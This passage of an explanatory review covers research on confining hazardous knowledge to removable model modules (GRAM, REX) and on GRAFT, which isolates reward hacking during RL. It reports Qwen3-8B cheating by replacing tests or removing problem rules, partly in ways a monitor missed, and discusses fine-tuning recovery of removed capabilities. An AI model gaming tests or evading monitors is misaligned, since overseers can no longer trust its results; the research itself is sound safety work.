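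GRAM handled several active modules better than the LoRA model did. Its virology score was about the same with all four modules on as with only the virology module on, although GRAM had never trained with all four on. The LoRA model got worse in every category when all its adapters were on. The shape of the module doesn't obviously explain this difference, since a version of GRAM built from LoRA adapters had nearly the same capability profile as the usual version in a separate test.

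The methods differed more when labels were incomplete. In an experiment with 400-million-parameter models, Roland and colleagues hid half of the labels. Filtering and LoRA had to treat unlabelled text as general, so they trained the shared weights on hazardous text. GRAM ran and updated every part of the model on unlabelled text. With all the modules removed, GRAM's ratio for the specialised subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for the other two methods. Its core ratio was slightly lower than filtering's, at 0.96 against 0.99.

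The proposed explanation is *absorption*. Once the virology module has learned to recognise virology from labelled papers, an unlabelled virology paper mostly strengthens what is already in that module. *Beyond Data Filtering* provides some direct support, as unlabelled examples of the unwanted subject mainly updated the parameters set aside for it. Roland and colleagues had not tested whether this happens in GRAM. Their missing labels were also spread through the data, whereas a real classifier might miss every document of one kind, such as laboratory protocols in a rare language. The module might then have no similar labelled text to learn from.

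#### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, with more training data for larger models, using the profile that keeps only virology. As size increased, filtered models fell further behind the baseline on removed subjects but stayed close to it on the core and virology. GRAM and LoRA followed the same pattern. The gap probably grows because small models mostly learn general language, which they can get from any text, while larger ones also learn specialised facts that general text does not contain.

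Larger models also seemed to resist fine-tuning better, but the test became easier to pass as models grew because it always used half a million tokens of fine-tuning data. That was about a fifth of the smallest model's training text on each specialised subject and about 0.2% of the largest model's. The trend might be much weaker if an attacker scaled up the fine-tuning data along with the model.

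The results at 2 and 5 billion parameters come from single runs. GRAM's unusually high virology score at 5 billion is probably due to a change in how the software accumulated gradients, as the researchers say.

### Moving hazardous knowledge out of a finished model

GRAM has to start with pretraining, so it doesn't help a developer whose model already exists. In October 2026, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, presented REX, which works on finished mixture-of-experts models:

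1. Run hazardous and general text through the model and count how often the router picks each expert. In each layer, copy the eight experts that hazardous text favours most compared with general text. Multiply the originals by a factor between 0.3 and 0.7 to weaken them.
2. Train on both kinds of text. General text runs without the copies and updates the original experts, while hazardous text can update only the copies. Both train the router, with added penalties that push it to send hazardous text to the copies.
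3. Remove the copies and treat the rest with RMU, an unlearning method that pushes the activations for hazardous text towards a random direction.
4. Put the copies back and fine-tune the complete model to follow instructions. Approved users get this model, and the public gets it without the copies.

In four of the six experiments, REX was set to keep the copied experts fixed during the second step. In those experiments, it duplicated experts that already had the knowledge, then weakened and retrained the originals, rather than moving knowledge into the copies by training them.

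The table shows accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Guessing would score 25%, and the original model scored 83.2%.

| Stage | With the copied experts | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| After the second step | 81.8% | 62.9% |
| After unlearning | 80.8% | 32.4% |
| After fine-tuning with the copies in place | 81.7% | 42.8% |
| After fine-tuning without the copies | Not applicable | 63.0% |

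Removing the copied experts left most of the hazardous knowledge in the model, and unlearning removed much of what remained. The same unlearning applied directly to the original model lowered its score to 41.6%. The copied experts do matter, though. In a test on another model, Intern-S2, deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts hardly changed the score.

The benefit of REX appears mainly after fine-tuning. All the fine-tuning runs used 250 million tokens of instructions without the life-science material. The model that had only undergone unlearning went back up to 78.8%, compared with 42.8% for REX. But the 42.8% applies when a developer fine-tunes the complete model and then removes the experts. Someone who downloads a public model has no copied experts to absorb the new training, so the 63.0% in the last row is a better guide to what they could recover. Fine-tuning on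 biology would presumably recover more.

REX did better on cybersecurity. The full procedure lowered Qwen's score on the corresponding test from 57.6% to 27.3%, while fine-tuning without the copies lowered it to 35.9%.

Removing hazardous knowledge also removed legitimate knowledge. In the biology experiments, MMLU scores fell by 4.0 to 5.6 points before fine-tuning. Biology and health questions make up 15% of MMLU but accounted for 57–75% of the drop. The public version would therefore be a worse study aid for a medical student, which is the kind of loss that access control was supposed to reduce.

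### Isolating unwanted behaviour during reinforcement learning

Gradient routing can also separate habits from skills. A model trained by reinforcement learning may learn *reward hacking*, which means earning the reward without doing the task as intended. Developers can use a monitor to detect and penalise this, but the model may then learn kinds of cheating that the monitor misses.

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) use the monitor to choose which parameters each attempt updates, rather than to set the reward. Their method, GRAFT, shares its name with the unrelated system for moving adapters between base models. It adds two adapters to a frozen model, one to keep and one to discard. Both run while the model attempts the task. Attempts that the monitor flags update only the discard adapter, at double strength, while all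 other attempts update both. The model also practises with the keep adapter alone, normally on separate tasks where cheating is impossible. After training, the developer deletes the discard adapter.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B had to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target value, then return its solution and the program that tests that solution. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, by removing the rule that each number may appear only once, or by changing the problem. The monitor detected only the first method.

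With a penalty for flagged attempts, the model stopped replacing the test but removed the rule in about 26% of attempts. A developer who trusted the monitor would have thought the model was honest. With GRAFT, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of attempts during training, but deleting the discard adapter stopped almost all cheating. The model solved about 16 percentage points more problems than the starting model on a version of the task where cheating was impossible. When both adapters learned from every attempt, deleting one still left cheating at about 22%, so the routing helped remove the cheating.

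In this experiment, GRAFT may have worked because replacing the test already earned full reward, which gave the model little incentive to learn the other tricks. That can't explain the results of some smaller experiments, where a 135-million-parameter model kept using undetected tricks throughout training but mostly lost them when the discard adapter was removed. Absorption might explain those results, but Ward and colleagues found only weak evidence for it.

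They also trained Qwen3-32B to imitate recorded coding sessions. Half of the sessions contained cheating, and only a fifth of those were labeled. When prompted to cheat, the finished model cheated on none of 99 tasks, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30%. Without that prompt, the models from most methods cheated on fewer than about 5% of tasks, and the differences between methods were unclear. They did only one training run per method.

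GRAFT can fail if the model starts to cheat on every attempt, because it then has no honest solutions to learn from. Deleting one adapter may also remove part of the skill, since honest attempts update both adapters. A reward penalty often gave better performance on the intended task, so GRAFT makes most sense where undetected cheating would do serious harm.

### Capability profiles in use

A provider that runs the model on its own servers could store a profile of approved modules for each customer and switch on only those modules. A jailbreak can't reach a module that isn't running, which is an advantage over refusals. The weak point becomes the provider's system of accounts and approvals. Each profile also needs its own safety tests, like any other combination of modules.

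None of this protects the complete weights. Anyone who steals them, or any employee of the provider who can copy them, has every module and can switch them all on. For an open release, the developer has to remove the hazardous modules before publishing, and can't control how much people fine-tune the model afterward. Roland and colleagues expect that enough data and computation would recover part of a removed capability even from a filtered model.

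A capable model might also rebuild the skill without fine-tuning. It would still know general biology and chemistry, and a user could paste research papers into the prompt. The GRAM experiments measured how well models predict specialised text, and the REX experiments used multiple-choice questions, so neither tested whether someone could get useful help with a dangerous project. More advanced models will probably be better at working out missing steps, so removal that is enough for a 5-billion-parameter model may not be enough for a frontier model.

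GRAM's models had not had instruction tuning or reinforcement learning either, and Roland and colleagues don't know whether those stages would strengthen or weaken the separation. The REX results suggest that developers should keep the modules attached during later training and remove them only at the end.
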